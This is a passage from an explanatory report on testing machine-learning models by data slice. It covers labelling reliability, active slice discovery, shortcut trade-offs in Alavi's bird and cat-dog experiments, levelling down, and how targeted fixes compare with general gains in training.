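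Human checks of SkillEval's labels were more encouraging. Three engineers examined 780 question-skill pairs, and a majority accepted 652 of them, or 83.6%. The check covered only skills GPT-4o mini had assigned, so it couldn't identify skills the model had left out.

Wrong labels usually raise a model's measured accuracy on a weak slice by adding questions that don't need the skill being tested. Suppose a model's accuracy is 40% on questions that need the skill and 80% on all others. If 83.6% of the questions in the slice need the skill, the measured accuracy is 46.6%. If only 54.7% do, the measured accuracy is 58.1%, which hides nearly half of the 40-point gap.

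Running the same labelling model again is a poor test of its labels, because it may repeat its mistakes. *FLASK* (2023) compared graders who scored answers skill by skill. Agreement was 0.835 among three runs of GPT-4 and 0.488 among three people, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4's greater consistency doesn't show that its scores were right.

In EvalTree and TIDE, the labelling model affects which questions each slice contains, so its influence may be larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that TIDE should tolerate moderate changes of labelling model, because its results depend more on how it selects rules than on the rules proposed. But their experiment used the same proposed rules throughout, so it didn't test this. For EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues tried another clustering method but kept GPT-4o mini's labels. A direct test would be to rebuild the tree with labels from a different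 company's model and check whether the same weaknesses appear. Until someone does this, developers can have a person check a sample of questions from any slice they plan to act on.

### Asking a person about the doubtful cases

People can also decide which examples belong to a slice from the start, but labelling thousands of them is slow. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work by selecting which examples people label. Their program uses a few labelled examples to train a small classifier that predicts whether others belong to the slice. It then selects the examples with the least certain predictions for people to label, adds those labels to the training data and repeats. If the classifier gives three comments probabilities of 0.97, 0.52 and 0.08 of belonging to the slice, the program selects the second.

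They tested this on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, using slices that people had already defined. Some slices contained comments that mention a group, such as women or Christians. Others were based on readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness. The classifiers took Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of each comment as input. The table gives the best accuracy on the "disagree" slice.

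| Classifier | Llama's representation | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Raw embedding | 85.8% | 250 |
| Neural network | Sparse features | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Support vector machine | Raw embedding | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Support vector machine | Sparse features | 83.0% | 1,000 |

A separate network produces the sparse features by breaking the embedding into many features, only a few of which are active for any one comment. The best result used 2% of the 12,504 available labels. Asking about uncertain cases worked better than asking about random ones.

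These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice, because always answering "no" would score well if the slice were small. Each figure is also the highest test accuracy that a setup reached, so luck probably raised it.

The number of labels needed also depended on the type of slice. A few hundred were enough for slices about women or Christians, which often share particular words. With fewer than 1,000 labels, the support vector machine barely improved at recognizing some of the reaction slices. Zhang and colleagues measured only how well the program recognized members of a slice, not whether a toxicity detector failed on them. A developer would still have to compare the detector's error rate inside and outside the slice.

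## Does fixing failing slices make a model better overall?

Fixing a slice can remove only the errors in that slice, so the overall gain is small when the slice is small. The fix can also add errors elsewhere, so a developer has to check every other slice and decide how much each kind of error matters.

### The most a fix can gain

In the running example, a model gets 40% of a 500-case slice wrong and 4% of the other 9,500 cases. Bringing the slice down to 4% prevents 180 errors and lowers the overall error rate from 5.8% to 4.0%. Even a perfect fix would lower it only to 3.8%. Fixing a slice can lower the overall rate by at most the slice's share of the cases times its error rate, which here is 0.05 × 40%, or 2 percentage points.

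A small rise in the error rate on other cases can cancel the gain. If the error rate on the other 9,500 cases rose by 1.9 points, from 4% to 5.9%, the model would make as many errors as before. For a slice with 1% of the cases, a one-point rise in the error rate on the rest would cancel a 99-point improvement on the slice.

This ceiling depends on the test's mix of cases as well as on the model. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces in *Gender Shades*, and IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of them. Fixing all those errors would have cut its overall error rate from 12.1% to 4.7%. If darker-skinned women had made up 3% of the faces, the same fix would have lowered the overall rate by about one percentage point.

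### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A model can rely on several shortcuts at once. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on another, and they called this the "Whac-A-Mole" problem. Their UrbanCars images have two shortcuts, because both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tried Just Train Twice on these images. The method closed the accuracy gap for cars on unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for cars beside unusual objects to 16.4 points.

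Alavi explains the effect with a simplified classifier. Each case has a core feature, such as the bird itself, and several shortcuts, such as the background. If a feature agrees with the right answer in a share *p* of the training cases, its strength is *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The classifier adds the strengths of the features that point to the right answer and subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. When the core feature points to the right answer, the total is

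$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{right}}s_j-\sum_{\text{wrong}}s_j$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts. The classifier gets the case right if *M* is above zero.

A developer can "cover" a shortcut by editing the training examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, for instance by pasting each bird onto a random background. The classifier then gives the shortcut no weight, so it no longer contributes to either sum.

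Suppose the core feature agrees with the right answer 80% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their strengths are 1.39, 2.94 and 2.20. The table gives *M* for cases where the core feature agrees with the right answer.

| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Background | 0.64 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Watermark | 2.13 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
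| Both | −3.76 | −0.81 | 1.39 |

At first, the classifier fails only when both shortcuts, the background and the watermark, are misleading. Covering the background makes it fail whenever the watermark is misleading, because a helpful background can no longer outweigh the watermark. The classifier now fails on two slices instead of one, even though the lowest total has risen from −3.76 to −0.81.

Alavi proves that covering another shortcut always raises the lowest total, so worst-group accuracy never falls in this simplified setting. But an individual slice with a positive total changes from right to wrong if the covered shortcut had contributed at least that much. A developer doesn't have to cover every shortcut, because the classifier gets every slice right once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

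Average accuracy can fall even when the worst slice improves. On new data like the training data, the classifier in the example is right 96.7% of the time with nothing covered, 90% with the background covered and 80% with both shortcuts covered. The shortcuts help as long as they match the label. Giving them up makes sense if they are likely to stop matching it in use, or if mistakes on the exceptions are especially harmful.

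### What happened to trained image networks

Alavi then tested the predictions on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto land and water scenes. In training, the background matched the bird 95% of the time, and a semi-transparent watermark matched it 90% of the time.

Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with only a misleading watermark. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds with only a misleading background. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered and 98.2% with both. Ordinary training had reached 98.9% on images like those in the training set, so covering both lowered accuracy there by at most 0.7 points. This drop was much smaller than in the invented example because the birds themselves were easy to tell apart.

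The losses were larger in a harsher test with pictures of cats and dogs. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, including a colored tint and a border, each matching the label 95% of the time. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. But covering them one by one lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut had been helpful and another was still misleading.

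Alavi also trained networks on images with eight shortcuts and covered only four of them. Learning to ignore those four did not help the networks ignore the rest. On slices where only the uncovered shortcuts were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average. It fell significantly on 11 of the 15 slices and rose on none.

Mistakes in the edited images can make a fix worse than doing nothing. In one version of the bird experiment, Alavi covered only the background, but 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other kind and kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 66.5% after ordinary training.

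On the original Waterbirds task, automatically generated edits rarely damaged the bird but often failed to change the type of background. They raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact background swaps raised it to 93.5%.

### Closing a gap by making other slices worse

Developers can also narrow the gap between slices by making the model worse on slices where it used to do well, which is known as levelling down. Each change in the table narrows the gap in the running example from 36 to 16 percentage points.

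| Change | Error on the slice | Error elsewhere | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 5.8% |
| Improve the slice | 20% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Make the other cases worse | 40% | 24% | 24.8% |
| Do some of each | 30% | 14% | 14.8% |

All three changes look equally successful if only the gap is measured. Worst-group accuracy is a better measure because it doesn't improve when the other cases get worse. But it still improves in the last row, where the error rate more than triples for 95% of cases. The developer needs to compare each slice's error rate before and after the change.

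The risk is greatest when a rule requires equal error rates and one slice is harder to predict. In the earlier example of two calibrated slices, equalizing the error rates raised total errors from 400 to about 536.

When a model allocates a limited benefit, fixing its errors for one group can take places from another. When the health-care model's developers changed its label from cost to a measure that included health, sicker Black patients could take places that had gone to healthier white patients. The number of places stayed the same, but more of them went to people with greater medical needs.

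### Failures that testing by slice can miss

A developer can't measure a model's error rate on a slice that has no cases in the test data. If one case in 1,000 belongs to a slice, a random test set of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing none. A developer would need about 10,000 random cases to get ten from the slice, and ten are too few for a reliable estimate.

A test can also leave out a whole ability. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 17 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting connected shapes. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 puzzles (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 solved only 3, despite its strong results on reasoning and coding tests. If those tests contained no comparable puzzles, slicing their results more finely wouldn't have exposed the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones tested.

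A slice becomes a less reliable test when a developer keeps using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 20% on a slice, and the developer tests each one on 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the version that scores best will appear to have an error rate of about 13%. Versions tested on the same cases usually make many of the same errors, which narrows the gap between apparent and true error rates but doesn't remove it.

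The search for failing slices also has no natural end. When a dataset records enough attributes, many cases have a unique combination of them, and any such case that the model gets wrong forms a slice with an error rate of 100%.

Setting a minimum slice size helps, but the worst of 1,000 equally good slices still looks bad by chance, as the earlier example showed. A team that kept repairing the worst slice until none looked bad would never finish. It makes more sense to repair slices that still fail on held-out data and whose errors do enough harm to justify the work.

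### When a failing slice points to a wider weakness

Several failing slices may have the same cause, in which case fixing them one at a time is wasteful. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, to look for remaining weaknesses. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

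Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. How much worse the model did on visual questions depends on how many of the questions were visual. If half were visual, their error rate was 2.7 times that of the other questions. If three-quarters were visual, the two error rates were about the same.

Extra reasoning improved the models' answers much less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols. This second result is a better clue to the cause, because a model that has misread a picture can reason correctly and still get the wrong count. Such misreading could affect mugs, neon signs and many other subjects, so more training pictures of steaming mugs would probably fix only a small part of the problem.

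The best models' errors also don't seem to come from a few impossible questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one right in every family, but they succeeded consistently in only 85.8% of families on average. A model that got each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in 88.5% of families. Much of the inconsistency could therefore come from occasional mistakes spread across the test, and training on the particular variants the models failed would do little to prevent those.

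Su and colleagues, who tested models on similar visual questions, caution that a wrong answer doesn't show what caused it. A developer can test whether errors on different tasks share a cause by training the model on one task and measuring its performance on the others. If training on counting objects also makes the model better at reading colors, the two slices probably share a weakness. If only counting improves, the weaknesses may be separate, or what the model learned may be too narrow to help with other tasks.

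### Targeted fixes and general advances

The largest recent gains in language models came from changes that improved many abilities at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how Anthropic's models first learn to predict text (pretraining) and then practice tasks such as writing code and solving science problems (reinforcement learning). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

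Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, or about 36-fold over two years.

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains even when pretraining hardly changes. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, which uses a score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures errors in predicting text, so lower is better.

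| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly concludes from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has since begun to improve again.

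Reinforcement learning can include a great deal of targeted work. Anthropic uses thousands of separate training environments, and some may address weaknesses that developers had noticed. The capability scores don't separate the effect of those environments from that of better general methods, so they don't show that targeted work is unimportant.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques mostly draw on abilities the model gained in pretraining. If so, a targeted fix should work best when the model already has the ability it needs but doesn't use it reliably, as with retraining the last layer of an image network.

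General improvements in data can also help a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with public methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At their largest training budget, newer data made training 12.0 times more efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The newer collections were larger and better filtered but weren't aimed at a particular model's failing slices. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help less in larger models, which have more capacity for low-quality text.

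### Comparing the two at equal cost

A fair comparison gives targeted and general training the same budget, as Alavi did on the bird photographs with two shortcuts. The method that chose edits by measuring which ones changed the network's scores, and then checked a sample of them for errors, reached a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%, compared with 76.3% for random edits from the same library. The library included edits that didn't affect either shortcut, such as cropping, so random selection wasted part of its budget on them.

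Broad training improved accuracy more than targeted training in Alavi's language experiment, where models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The test was designed to catch models that rely on superficial patterns. Accuracy was 59.0% after ordinary training, 62.8% after training on the kinds of rewritten sentences suggested by the model's mistakes, and 64.7% after training on all 12 available kinds. The search through the model's mistakes had identified only features of style, so the targeted training may have missed other causes of error.

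Experiments on synthetic data also gave mixed results. EvalTree's guidance clearly beat a general description on MATH, but its advantage over random questions was small in law and finance. All these comparisons used fairly small models. They also compared only the resources used for training, leaving out the extra work a targeted method needs to find and check the slices.

Some targeted fixes help beyond the cases that prompted them. EvalTree's training data raised overall accuracy on MATH, and MCGrad improved the overall ranking of cases in most of Meta's live models. In Alavi's language experiment, even the less successful targeted training raised accuracy by 3.8 points on a separately designed test. But the eight-shortcut experiment shows that developers can't assume this, so they should also test on slices not used in the fix.

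### Small slices with serious errors

Overall error counts every mistake equally, so it can greatly understate the value of fixing a rare slice. Suppose the 500 cases in the running example are patients with untreated collapsed lungs, and missing one does 20 times as much harm as an average error elsewhere. The table compares fixing the slice with a general improvement that prevents the same number of errors.

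| | Errors on the slice | Errors elsewhere | All errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 | 380 | 580 | 4,380 |
| Error on the slice cut to 4% | 20 | 380 | 400 | 780 |
| Every error rate cut by 31% | 138 | 262 | 400 | 3,022 |

Both changes lower overall error from 5.8% to 4.0%, but fixing the slice removes 82% of the harm, compared with 31% for the general improvement. The general improvement leaves the slice with an error rate of 27.6%, ten times the rate elsewhere.

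Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If the 500 cases came from ten people who each used a system 50 times, an error rate of 40% would mean an average of 20 failures per person. If the same 200 errors were spread evenly over 200 people, each person would experience one failure, which may be much easier to tolerate or correct.

Whether a fix is worthwhile can depend on how heavily errors on the slice are weighted. If they count 20 times as much as other errors, the error rate on the other cases could rise from 4% to almost 42% before it cancelled the benefit of the fix. If all errors count equally, it could rise only to 5.9%. Developers should therefore agree on the weights with people who understand the harm the errors cause, before seeing which version of the model scores better with those weights.
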